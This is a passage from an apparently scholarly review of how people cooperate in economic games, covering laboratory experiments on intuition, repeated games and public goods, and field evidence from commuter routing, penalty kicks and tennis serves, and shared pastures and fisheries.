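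The result is some evidence that people have a selfish impulse to take from a common stock, but the effect was small and only just reached significance in one of two experiments, so it needs repeating. The comparison between the versions bears more directly on whether instincts follow payoffs, because a reaction that tracked the payoffs would have been the same in both. In the second experiment, players in a hurry contributed 7.2 percentage points more in the provision version than in the maintenance version, while players who waited contributed only 1.3 points more. In the first experiment, however, the gap was about as large for players who waited as for those in a hurry.

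### Why a quick choice need not be an intuitive one

Many studies set no time limit and just record how long people take. People answer quickly when a choice is easy for them, whether they rely on intuition or deliberation, so faster answers from cooperators than from defectors don't by themselves show that cooperation is intuitive.

Suppose two players each expect their partner to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. One cares only about their own points, and the other cares equally about both players' points. Both work out the value of each choice in the same way and take longer to decide when the values are close. The table shows how much more the better choice is worth to each player in the usual game, and in one where defecting against a cooperator earns 3.1 points instead of 5.

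| | Selfish player | Altruistic player | Who decides faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation of 5 | Defects, ahead by 2 | Cooperates, ahead by 1 | The defector |
| Temptation of 3.1 | Defects, ahead by 0.1 | Cooperates, ahead by 2.9 | The cooperator |

Someone who equated speed with intuition would conclude that people are instinctively selfish in the first game and instinctively cooperative in the second, although neither player used intuition in either game. Rand and Kraft-Todd accept that quick answers are a poor guide to intuition, and that researchers have to change how people think instead of just timing them.

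Goeschl and Lohse urge caution about time-pressure experiments as well as response times. According to Chen and Krajbich, time pressure can strengthen whatever leaning a person already has, which would make generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish. The average effect would then depend on how many people of each kind took part.

Timing can still be useful for studying differences between people. D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*, asked 652 participants to choose how to divide 96 points between themselves and three others. The most selfish option gave the chooser 30 points and the others 51, 9 and 6. The most generous gave the chooser 24 and the others 42, 18 and 12, so choosing it over the most selfish option cost the chooser 18 euro cents.

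Participants also answered a questionnaire about how readily they take other people's point of view. High scorers who took longer to decide made slightly more selfish choices, while low scorers who took longer made slightly more generous ones, though the trend among low scorers was not statistically significant. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues suggest that people who easily imagine others' situations think of them at once and only later consider what they would give up by being generous, while other people may need time to think of anyone else.

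This is plausible, but the experimenters did not control how long anyone took, so the times may reflect how hard each person found the choice. A separate test of how well people resist tempting wrong answers to puzzles did not show the same pattern. The pattern was reversed for empathic concern, meaning sympathy rather than imagination. The Norwegian experiment did control time and found hardly any such differences, but it used a different game.

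### Instinct, equilibrium and the group's total

The amounts players gave are more informative about what gut reactions track than the comparison between hurried and unhurried players, which has received nearly all the attention. Across the 21 laboratories, hurried and unhurried players both gave an average of about 61% of their endowment. The one-shot equilibrium is to give nothing, and the social optimum for the four players is to give everything. Hurried people were therefore far from the equilibrium, and their groups got about 61% of the possible gain from cooperating. Confusion does not explain this, because hurried people who understood the payoffs also gave about 61%.

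It is harder to tell whether participants were following a habit suited to everyday games. If giving were mostly a habit that people drop once they see it doesn't pay, those who had to wait should have given much less. In the pooled estimates, discouraging deliberation raises cooperation by 1 to 3 points, a small part of 61. Most of the giving must come from something that persists after half a minute's thought. That could be concern for other people, a wish to do one's share if others do theirs, or a habit too strong for a short pause to break.

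A difference of zero does not show that intuitions are selfish either. If people had selfish instincts and overcame them by thinking, hurried players would have given less than the others, but in the large replication they gave about the same amount. Opposite effects in different people could also cancel out. If hurrying raised giving by 10 points in half the population and lowered it by 10 in the other half, the average would not change.

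A time limit may also fail to isolate intuition. Participants in the 21 laboratories read the rules before the clock started, including a plain statement that they would personally lose money by contributing, so some had probably already made up their minds. They also chose without knowing what the others in their group would do, so nobody had to decide how to treat a known free-rider. In that situation, a habit of reciprocity and a concern for the group's total would lead to different choices.

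## Experiments that change the incentives

A time limit changes how people think about a game. Experimenters can also give people plenty of time and change the game itself, for example by making the same two players more likely to meet again. If that makes cooperation an equilibrium, people who want to earn as much as possible have a reason to cooperate more. If they cooperate more from their first choice, the cause must be something they brought with them, such as an instinct, a habit or a quick calculation. If they do so only after ten games, they probably learned it in the laboratory.

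### Repeating the prisoner's dilemma

In most of these experiments, the same pair continues after each round with a known probability δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Nearly all participants played at least seven games, usually with a new partner each time.

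Earlier experimenters had let people play only one game at each value of δ, and found small effects. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan raised δ from 0.105 to 0.895, and first-round cooperation rose from 19% to 36%. The table shows Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates, from the newer data, of how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with similar payoffs. The payoffs are equivalent to the usual ones with a temptation of 4 points instead of 5, so cooperation can be an equilibrium if δ is at least one-third.

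| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

In their first game, about half of people cooperate even when cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, and a very high δ raises cooperation by only 14 percentage points. By the fifteenth game, it raises cooperation by 61 points, although fewer experiments lasted that long. First reactions therefore follow the equilibrium only weakly, and behaviour gets much closer to it with practice.

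Newcomers do not seem to misunderstand δ. When Dal Bó asked participants in an earlier experiment how many rounds to expect, 71% gave the exact average for a δ of 0.5 and 56% did for 0.75. They lack experience of other players. People whose last partner began by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next game. They were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate if their last game had lasted 15 rounds instead of 5. The first reaction is sensible, since a partner's choice is evidence about the other people in the room. The second is harder to justify, because the length of one game does not help predict the length of the next.

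With experience, people mostly learn when not to cooperate. In games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, first-round cooperation fell from 34% in the first game to 14% in the seventh. Where it could be, average cooperation hardly changed, from 51% to 49%. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette had already concluded from their own experiments that cooperation survives experience only if it is a possible equilibrium. The pooled data show that this condition is far from sufficient.

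### How many cooperators are enough

Results varied widely around the 49% average. In one experiment with a δ of 0.875 and a small temptation, 86% cooperated by the seventh game. In another, with a δ of 0.75, very few did, although cooperation was an equilibrium there too. The game in the second experiment was equivalent to the usual one with a sucker's payoff of −15 instead of 0.

The sucker's payoff does not affect whether cooperation can be an equilibrium, because in a cooperative equilibrium nobody gets it. But it matters to a player who isn't sure what the partner will do. Suppose δ is 0.75, and a share *q* of people are permanent retaliators while the rest always defect. With the usual points, a permanent retaliator expects 12 points from a game with another retaliator and 3 from a game with a defector. A constant defector expects 8 and 4. Retaliating thus earns 4 points more than defecting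 against a retaliator and 1 point less against a defector, so cooperating is the better choice if *q* is above one-fifth. If the sucker's payoff is −15, retaliating earns 16 points less against a defector, and *q* has to be above four-fifths.

This figure predicts behaviour better than the equilibrium threshold does. In games where cooperating is worthwhile even if only half of the others are retaliators, 56% cooperated by the seventh game and 63% by the fifteenth. In all other games, the rates were 16% and 20%. Cooperation was very common only where a small minority of cooperators would make it worthwhile. In the game where 86% cooperated, the share needed was about 5%.

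So experienced players behave more like people choosing a best reply to an unknown mix of opponents than like people simply picking the best equilibrium available, which is reasonable given their uncertainty.

### What players do after a defection

Researchers can estimate people's strategies from their choices, but this is difficult when everyone cooperates. Dal Bó and Fréchette have also asked experienced players to specify a complete plan that the computer could carry out. In those experiments, T was 50, P was 25, S was 12, and R was either 32 or 48. The table gives the percentage of people who chose each of four strategies.

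| R | δ | Always defect | Permanent retaliation | Tit for tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 53 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 47 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 32 | 0.9 | 14 | 17 | 39 | 2 |
| 48 | 0.5 | 25 | 36 | 19 | 3 |
| 48 | 0.75 | 12 | 35 | 30 | 8 |

When R is 32, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if δ is at least 0.72. At 0.75, just above that threshold, nearly half of players still always defect. At 0.9, most of them have switched to strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection.

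Hardly anyone cooperates unconditionally. In 15 of 17 sets of conditions from six papers, most of the strategies were constant defection, permanent retaliation or tit for tat. Most people who cooperate therefore stop when they meet a defector. That is consistent with a habit suited to repeated dealings, but not with trying to maximise the pair's total in each round. But these people had plenty of practice and had thought their plans through, so they may act differently on impulse.

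Kindness also seems to matter less in repeated games than one might expect. In work the survey covers, Dreber and co-authors found that people who gave more in a dictator game cooperated more in repeated games only if cooperation could not be an equilibrium. When it could be an equilibrium, generous and selfish people cooperated about equally often, and most participants said they were trying to earn the most points in the long run. Reuben and Suetens asked players to choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it wasn't. Players defected more often in the last round, and few cooperated in it even when they knew their partner had.

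### Habits carried into one-shot games

If the social heuristics hypothesis is right, people who get used to different games should bring different habits to a one-shot game. Peysakhovich and Rand tested this in *Habits of Virtue* by having 96 participants spend about 20 minutes getting used to one of two versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, assigned by session. Both versions paid 4 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and nothing for being exploited.

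| | Cooperative version | Uncooperative version |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation | 5 | 6 |
| δ | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Games and rounds played | 10 games, 53 rounds | 45 games, 51 rounds |

As intended, most people learned to cooperate in the first version and to defect in the second. Everyone then played the same one-shot games with anonymous partners. In the dictator game, people from the cooperative version gave away an average of 22.7% of their money, compared with 9.5% for people from the uncooperative version. In a trust game, one player can hand over money, which the experimenter triples, and the other decides how much to return. People from the cooperative version returned 33.7%, and people from the uncooperative version returned 22.1%.

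Different expectations of others could explain some of the results, since people from the uncooperative version also expected less money back when they trusted someone. But expectations play no part in the dictator game. Peysakhovich and Rand repeated that game online with 237 Americans, using recipients who had not played the earlier games. People from the cooperative version gave away 27.4% of their money on average, and those from the uncooperative version gave 16.5%. The uncooperative group had started with more money to make up for their lower earnings, so the difference in giving was not due to the cooperative group being richer.

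In a second experiment, with 122 people, those from the cooperative version spent more of their own money to punish someone who had been selfish towards a third person. Each unit they spent took 5 units from the offender, so it lowered the combined total by 6. Besides a general wish to make others better off, these people had picked up a greater willingness to enforce cooperation, which is useful in games where people meet again.

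This is the most direct evidence that the games people usually play shape how they treat strangers. It is less clear that their intuitions changed. Peysakhovich and Rand gave participants puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. The earlier games had a clear effect on the 65 people who missed at least one puzzle, but no significant effect on the 31 who got them all right. This pattern fits the hypothesis, but people who solve such puzzles may differ from others in many ways besides how much they rely on intuition. Also, no group went straight to the one-shot games, so the experiment can't show whether the cooperative version made people kinder or the uncooperative one made them meaner.

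The habits may not last long, either. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two experiments in which people moved from games where cooperation was an equilibrium to games where it wasn't. Cooperation was somewhat higher at first but quickly collapsed, as one would expect if people first respond out of habit and then learn from experience.

Gallotti and Grujić (2019), in *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, tried to separate intuition from deliberation by modelling how long people took to choose. In their model, a person starts with some leaning, which represents intuition, then deliberates by gathering evidence for and against cooperating, and chooses once the evidence is strong enough. They applied the model to fixed pairs who played 100 rounds, and to 169 students on a grid who each played eight neighbours at once. Both groups started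 at about 60% cooperation, but the pairs rose to nearly full cooperation while the students on the grid fell to about 20%.

The estimated leaning moved in the same direction as the other players' behaviour. On the grid, it turned towards defection during each phase of the experiment and returned to its original level after each pause. Gallotti and Grujić see this as a sign of a resilient, natural optimism about other people. But each pause also brought new neighbours, which gave players a good reason to start afresh. By then, the leaning had little effect on what people chose. A leaning that persists after an hour of defection could be innate or come from twenty years of dealing with mostly cooperative people.

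### Why giving declines

When a public goods game lasts several rounds, people usually give a substantial amount at first and then less and less. *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports a brain-stimulation experiment in which the control group's average contribution fell from 4.93 units in the first round to 3.14 in the tenth. The researchers classed 54% of that group as conditional cooperators, who give more when others do, and 21% as free-riders.

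Conditional cooperation can produce the decline by itself. Suppose a group has one free-rider and three people who each match what the other three members gave on average in the previous round. If the three start by giving 10 units each, each of them sees contributions of 10, 10 and 0, and gives 6.7 in the second round. They give 4.4 in the third round and 3 in the fourth. Their giving has fallen by more than two-thirds, although nobody has become more selfish or learned anything about the payoffs.

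The rival explanation is that many people give at first because they misunderstand the game, and stop as they learn that giving loses them money. Standard experiments show players both what the others gave and what they themselves earned, which makes the two explanations hard to distinguish. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) put 616 people into groups of four for nine rounds. They showed players in some groups only the contributions, in some only their own earnings, in some both, and in some neither.

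Giving fell faster among people who saw only their earnings than among those who saw only contributions, by 1.7 percentage points a round (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 2.7), or about 14 points over eight changes of round. Players who understand the rules can work out their earnings from the contributions, so seeing the earnings as well should make no difference to them. Information about other people's contributions had little or no effect on the decline, though it should have had a large effect if disappointment with free-riders were the main cause.

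Another kind of experiment replaces the other players with computers that contribute at random. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, participants choose how much to put in and see what comes out, without knowing about the computers or that the payoffs are those of a public goods game. Burton-Chellew and Guérin report that contributions in such experiments decline in much the same way as in ordinary public goods games. Disappointment with partners can't explain this decline, because participants don't know they have partners. This shows that learning from payoffs can cause a decline, although something else might still cause it when people know they are playing with others.

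Guangrong Wang and co-authors challenged the confusion account in 2024. They required participants to pass a quiz on the payoffs before playing, and reported that at most 4% then misunderstood the game. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (2024), Strømland, Koppel and colleagues point out that 74% of participants in one of those experiments still got another question wrong. The question was whether a player's most profitable contribution in a single round depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, because giving nothing always earns the player the most. Strømland and colleagues also cite an experiment with 2,042 people in which about 40% misunderstood a similar point after passing a quiz.

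Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and co-authors could not show that the quiz had reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with the usual, shorter instructions. In *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*, Wang, Li and colleagues maintain that confusion should not be used to explain cooperation in these games.

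Correcting a player's mistake about the payoffs and seeing what happens is more informative than a quiz, because a wrong answer does not prove that the mistake made the player give. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told some players which choices would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's. They found no significant difference between these players and the others in what they gave or what they expected of others. In the large replication of the time-pressure experiments, people who understood the payoffs also gave about as much as everyone else.

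Both accounts are probably partly right. Confusion seems unlikely to explain most of the early giving, because people still give when experimenters explain the game thoroughly. But watching their own earnings teaches people to give less, and conditional cooperation alone would not predict that. Someone may understand that giving loses money and still care more about the loss after seeing it on a screen every round, so part of what Burton-Chellew and Guérin call confusion may be inattention.

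First contributions can also be insensitive to the payoffs. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that people gave no more when the common pot paid a higher return, although only 2.8% said they had not fully understood the task. Giving nothing was the equilibrium whatever the return, so a selfish player had no reason to respond, but someone who cared about the group's total should have given more when each unit did more good. A rule such as "give about half" would explain the result better. However, people did respond to the gains from cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemmas that Gächter and colleagues ran.

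### Refusing an unfair share

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. The textbook prediction, based on subgame perfection, is that a responder who wants only money will accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this will offer the smallest amount possible. In experiments with students, proposers typically offer between 40% and 50% of the sum, and responders often reject offers below 20%.

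The generous offers may still be good for the proposer. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, and responders accept an offer of 10 only three times out of ten but always accept 40. A proposer then keeps 27 units on average by offering 10 and 60 by offering 40. Rejecting a low offer is a clearer departure from self-interest, since the responder gives up money in a game that will not be repeated. In daily life, someone with a reputation to protect may gain from getting angry at a low offer, but an anonymous responder who rejects one only loses money.

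These reactions vary between societies, so they may not be a fixed part of human nature. Joseph Henrich and co-authors compared them in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers, and published the full results in 2005. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost always accepted low offers. The Hadza of Tanzania also made low offers, but often rejected them. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people sometimes turned down offers of more than half the money, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it.

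No society behaved as the textbook predicts. People offered more in societies that traded more in markets and whose members gained more from working together. Within a society, individual differences such as wealth or sex did not reliably predict offers. Participants also seem to have looked for a familiar situation that resembled the game. When the Orma of Kenya heard the rules of a public goods game, they called it "harambee", their name for collecting money for local projects, and gave generously.

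This evidence fits the idea that people's reactions come from the games they usually play, and it covers a far wider range of lives than a student laboratory can. But Henrich and co-authors could not assign people to societies at random, and with only 15 societies it is hard to separate the effects of markets from those of everything else that varies with them. "Habits of Virtue" did assign people at random, but gave them only 20 minutes of a new culture. In that experiment, the earlier games also changed ultimatum offers less than they changed other kinds of giving, perhaps because even a selfish proposer has to worry about rejection.

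### The traveller's dilemma

Gut reactions can also earn more than equilibrium play. In 1994 the economist Kaushik Basu described a game in which an airline has lost two travellers' identical souvenirs and asks each to claim a value. It pays both the lower claim, but adds a bonus for whoever claimed less and deducts the same amount from the other. If the claims are equal, both get what they claimed.

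Suppose each traveller can claim any whole number of cents from 180 to 300, and the bonus and penalty are 5 cents. If both travellers claim 300, each gets 300. But either could claim 299 and get 304. The other would then do better with 298, and so on down to 180, which is the only equilibrium. The same reasoning holds for any penalty above 1 cent, so raising the penalty from 5 cents to 180 doesn't change the equilibrium.

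In 2001, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt reported results from one-shot games with both penalties. With a penalty of 180 cents, about 80% of people claimed the minimum, and the average claim was 201 cents. With a penalty of 5 cents, about 80% claimed the maximum, and the average was 280. The size of the penalty greatly changed what people claimed, although it does not affect the equilibrium.

The next table shows why this makes sense. It gives a traveller's payoff in cents, depending on what the other traveller claims.

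| | Other claims 300 | Other claims 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 300, penalty 5 | 300 | 175 |
| Claim 180, penalty 5 | 185 | 180 |
| Claim 300, penalty 180 | 300 | 0 |
| Claim 180, penalty 180 | 360 | 180 |

If everyone claims either 300 or 180 and the penalty is small, claiming 300 brings 115 cents more than claiming 180 when the other traveller also claims 300, and 5 cents less when the other claims 180. The high claim is therefore better on average as long as more than one person in 24 makes it. With the large penalty, it is always worse. Two people who both claim 300 are also close to an equilibrium when the penalty is small, since neither could gain more than 4 cents by switching to another claim, compared with 179 cents when the penalty is large.

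People who never think of undercutting by a cent therefore do better against each other than people who follow the argument to its end. Practice doesn't necessarily teach them to undercut, either. In an earlier experiment, Monica Capra, Goeree and co-authors had people play repeatedly with changing partners. Claims stayed close to the maximum when the penalty was small and approached the minimum when it was large. High claims in the traveller's dilemma are profitable when the penalty is small, so experience gives players little reason to lower them. In public goods games, by contrast, people learn to move towards the equilibrium because giving always loses money.

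### Reputation in a game without a payoff table

In all these games the experimenters wrote down the payoffs in advance. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, studied people playing Cleanup, a video game in which five players collect apples for money. Apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution. Any player can clean the river, which helps everyone, but no one can clean and pick apples at the same time.

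A player's strategy here consists of hundreds of small movements, so Hughes and colleagues had to estimate the payoffs from what people did. They counted anyone who cleaned for at least 76 steps in a two-minute episode as a cooperator, then compared how many apples people collected in different groups.

| | Everyone else cleans | Nobody else cleans |
|---|---|---|
| Player cleans | 372 | 150 |
| Player does not clean | 466 | 110 |

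Everyone does better if all five players clean than if none do, and a player gains by leaving the cleaning to the other four. But if nobody else is cleaning, a player seems to do better by cleaning, because otherwise the apples soon run out. Cleanup is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma for people, and someone who cleans in a group of free-riders may be acting in their own interest. These comparisons rest on averages, which are less certain than designed payoffs because the people who chose to clean may also have been better at the game.

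Each of the 120 participants played seven episodes in which players had different colours and could see how much everyone had cleaned, and seven in which the others all looked alike and their contributions were hidden. On average, groups cleaned for 396 steps and earned 1,227 points when players were identifiable, compared with 337 steps and 982 points when they were anonymous. Anonymous groups still did 85% as much cleaning and earned 80% as much, although Hughes and colleagues write that anonymity "destroys" cooperation.

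Concern for reputation is a plausible reason for the difference. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.0 when they were identifiable and 1.8 when they were not. Hughes and colleagues also trained computer players with a built-in penalty for contributing less than their group's average, and anonymity had a similar effect on them. This shows that such a motive could produce the result, but it doesn't show that people have it.

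Players also took turns at the river more often when they were identifiable, since turn-taking is easier when everyone can see who has just been there. Groups that took turns more earned more. Players could pay 4 points to fine somebody 40, and the threat of a fine works better if people can recognise the free-rider later. Some of the extra cleaning may therefore have come from better coordination or fear of punishment.

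Earnings did not change significantly between the first and last episodes in either condition. People apparently did not need several episodes to discover that cleaning pays when others can see who does it. They may have worked this out from the tutorials or arrived with a habit of doing their share when others are watching.

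## Behaviour outside the laboratory

People in an experiment know they are in one, and the experimenters set the payoff for each choice. In daily life, nobody has written the payoffs down. Traffic is a good place to start because travel time is easy to measure, both for each traveller and for everyone together.

### Neighbours on the way to school

In 2016, nearly 50,000 students in Singapore carried small sensors that logged their location every 13 seconds for several days. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) used the data to study morning trips from home to school. Discarding unreliable records left 32,588 trips by 15,875 students. An algorithm classified each trip as train, bus or car, based on the student's speed and distance from stations and bus stops.

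Judging whether someone chose a good route requires knowing how long the other routes would have taken. Monnot and colleagues therefore grouped students who lived within roughly 400 metres of each other, left home within the same 20 minutes, and went to the same school by the same kind of transport, private or public. The quickest trip in each group showed what had been possible that morning. If it took 24 minutes and a neighbour's trip took 29, the neighbour's regret was 5 minutes.

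Among students who were not the quickest in their group, the median regret was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean was about 6 minutes. With trips averaging around 29 minutes, that mean seems large for behaviour that Monnot and colleagues call nearly optimal, though much of it may be luck. If two neighbours take the same route and the length of each trip varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, the slower trip takes 4.5 minutes longer on average, although neither student could have chosen better.

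*Routing Games in the Wild* (2017), a follow-up by the same researchers, contains some evidence for this. In 113 of the 230 groups that had the same members on at least two days, the same student was always the quickest. Over two days, luck alone would produce that result in half of all pairs and a third of all trios. The groups averaged about 2.5 members, so the same student came first only a little more often than luck would predict. Few students seem to have known a route consistently better than their neighbours', as one would expect near an equilibrium.

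The measure misses any route nobody in the group tried. It also depends on which alternatives count. About 1,400 groups of neighbours included both car users and public transport users, and a car user was the quickest in nearly 80% of them. On average, students on buses and trains took about eight and a half minutes longer than the quickest car user, but a student whose family has no car could not have switched to driving.

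Just over 60% of students with more than one recorded trip always used the same mode of transport, and about 94% of that group also kept to the same route. This stability is informative because some learning rules never settle down. But the sensors recorded only two or three mornings for most of these students, and a stable choice need not be a best reply, since people can take the same slow road every day out of habit.

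### Estimating what a planner would save

Monnot and colleagues estimated the price of anarchy by dividing the students' total travel time by the total time Google Directions gave for the best routes. The ratio was 1.11 using driving times for a busy Tuesday morning and 1.22 using those for a quiet Sunday morning. It was about 1 for public transport users alone and between 1.40 and 1.94 for car users.

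Neither benchmark is the social optimum. Google recommends the quickest route for one person, given everyone else's traffic, whereas a planner would move many people at once. Braess's example shows that the Tuesday method can overstate or understate inefficiency. Before anybody tries the new link, journeys take 30 minutes and an app would recommend a route of just over 20, so the ratio would be almost 1.5 even though traffic is already at the social optimum. Once everybody uses the link, journeys take 40 minutes and no route is quicker, so the ratio would be 1 even though the price of anarchy is 4/3.

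The Sunday figure is easier to interpret because no planner can get people to school faster than they would travel on empty roads. Comparing with empty roads therefore gives an upper limit on the price of anarchy. The follow-up study uses only this comparison, takes Google's most optimistic driving times and assumes no waiting at stops. The limit is 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars.

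Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues concluded from the earlier range that Singapore's price of anarchy was definitely below 4/3. The later limit is slightly above 4/3, and the limit for cars is far above it, so the data do not establish this. They do suggest that Singapore's price of anarchy is well below 2.151, the theoretical maximum for roads whose delays grow with the fourth power of traffic. One reason may be that close to 80% of the commuters, unlike Pigou's drivers, considered only routes up to twice as long as the shortest one, as Benita and colleagues found.

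For other cities, researchers have mostly relied on models of drivers. In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2007), Youn, Jeong and Gastner took the main roads of Boston, London and New York from Google Maps and assumed that delays grow with the tenth power of traffic. They calculated how selfish drivers would spread out if they all made the same journey. From Harvard Square to Boston Common, the price of anarchy reached 1.30 at 10,000 vehicles an hour. The highest values for single journeys in London and New York were 1.24 and 1.28.

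Youn and colleagues describe the Boston figure as a waste of 30% of drivers' time, but it means that trips take 30% longer than necessary, so drivers waste 23% of their time. They also found real streets that act like Braess's extra road. In Boston, closing any one of six road links, out of 246, would have made the journey faster. The same was true of seven links in London and twelve in New York. The list of streets might change with other starting points and destinations.

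Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, came closer to observing drivers. They used average speeds for every minute of 2012 on more than 13,000 stretches of road in eastern Massachusetts to infer how many vehicles were using the highways. They then assumed that this traffic was in equilibrium and looked for the travel-time formula and the numbers of trips that would make it so. The price of anarchy averaged about 1.5 for afternoons in April, but the daily estimates in one of their networks ranged from close to 1 to more than 2.2. Estimation error probably accounts for part of that range, since the same roads are unlikely to have changed that much from one day to the next.

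| Place | What the researchers compared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Recorded trips with recommended trips | 1.11 to 1.22 |
| Singapore | Recorded trips with trips in no traffic | 1.34 (cars 1.86) |
| Boston, London, New York | Simulated selfish drivers with simulated optimum, one journey | Up to 1.30, 1.24 and 1.28 |
| Eastern Massachusetts | Traffic inferred from speeds with calculated optimum | About 1.5 on average |

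These figures are too different in kind to rank the cities. Only the Singapore study followed individuals, so only its data can provide evidence on whether people choose good routes, and the other two studies are based on the assumption that they do.

Many drivers now leave their choice of route to an app. According to *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023), researchers commonly model app users as minimising their own travel time, and some of these models link widespread app use to less efficient traffic. Zhang and colleagues suggest that apps could instead choose routes by counting both the travel time on each road and the delay that one more driver would cause everyone else. Traffic would then move towards the social optimum. But some users would get slower routes than a rival app would give them, so the choice of app would become a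 social dilemma too.

### Serves and penalty kicks

Athletes' aims are much clearer than drivers'. A driver on a slow road may have made a mistake, or may be avoiding a toll or enjoying the view, but a tennis player wants to win the point. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Players who always serve to the same side become easy to beat, so in equilibrium they have to vary the side at random.

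Researchers can test two consequences of equilibrium play. Serves to the left and right must win equally often, since otherwise the server should use the better side more. The order of serves must also be unpredictable, because a receiver could exploit any pattern.

Penalty kicks in football show how the proportions follow from the payoffs. In 2003, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta published an analysis of 1,417 kicks by professionals. The table gives the share that scored, by where the ball went and which way the goalkeeper dived. A kicker's stronger side depends on which foot they use.

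| | Goalkeeper dives to kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper dives to kicker's stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick to weaker side** | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| **Kick to stronger side** | 92.9% | 69.9% |

If goalkeepers dive to the kicker's weaker side 42.0% of the time, kickers score about 80% of the time on either side and have no reason to prefer one. If kickers aim for their weaker side 38.5% of the time, goalkeepers have no reason to prefer either dive. In practice, goalkeepers dived to that side 42.3% of the time and kickers aimed there 40.0% of the time. Palacios-Huerta also tested players individually and found that most had similar success rates on both sides and no detectable pattern in the order of their choices.

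Tennis players also came close to the equilibrium strategy when choosing where to serve. In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders studied ten important matches, which gave them 40 sets of serves to compare. The winning rates for left and right differed significantly in only one of the 40, and about two would be expected by chance. But the players switched sides too often for their choices to be random, a common mistake when people try to act randomly.

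Small samples make this test easy to pass. If a player hits 40 serves to each side and wins about 65% of them, chance alone produces a gap of 10 percentage points or more about a third of the time, so the test would detect only a very large departure from equilibrium. Wooders, Romain Gauriot and Lionel Page later examined nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Men's winning rates were very close to the prediction, and women's were somewhat less close. Higher-ranked players fitted the prediction better than lower-ranked ones.

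In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Axel Anderson and co-authors considered the whole service game, including second serves and serves aimed at the receiver's body, and rejected the hypothesis that all serving strategies are equally good. They calculated that most of the elite servers they studied could win noticeably more often by changing their mix of serves. Professionals are therefore near equilibrium by a simple standard, but under this stricter one they may still be losing points they could win.

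We can learn very little about moral intuition from these results. In a zero-sum game, every outcome gives the two players the same total, so an instinct cannot help or harm the pair as a whole. The players have also practised one situation for thousands of hours with immediate feedback, and their skill may not carry over to other games of the same kind. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that professional footballers played close to equilibrium in a laboratory card game modelled on penalties. Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley found no such advantage in 2010 when they tested footballers, poker players and bridge players.

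### Pastures, fisheries and canals

Shared resources are much closer to the social dilemmas that experimenters study. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal gets all the proceeds, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all".

Suppose five herders share a pasture, and each cow gives 120 − *N* litres of milk a week when there are *N* cows on it. The herd gives the most milk in total when there are 60 cows. If each herder keeps 12, each gets 720 litres. But if four keep 12, the fifth can get 1,296 litres by keeping 36. In equilibrium, each keeps 20 cows and gets only 400 litres. The loss is greater with more herders. Nineteen herders would get 684 litres between them in equilibrium, less than a fifth of the 3,600 litres the pasture could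 give.

Hardin thought the remedy was either private property or coercion that people had agreed to. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), described communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation canals for generations without ruining them. Many had done so without dividing the resource into private plots or handing it over to a distant government. Hardin later accepted that his argument applied only to an unmanaged commons.

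In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade residents to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Hay limited the size of each herd, and neighbours could easily count cows. The official who fined rule-breakers kept half of each fine. In the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, crews drew lots for their first fishing spot and then moved to the next spot each day, so every crew had turns at the best spots. If a crew took a good spot out of turn, the crew assigned to it would arrive to fish there.

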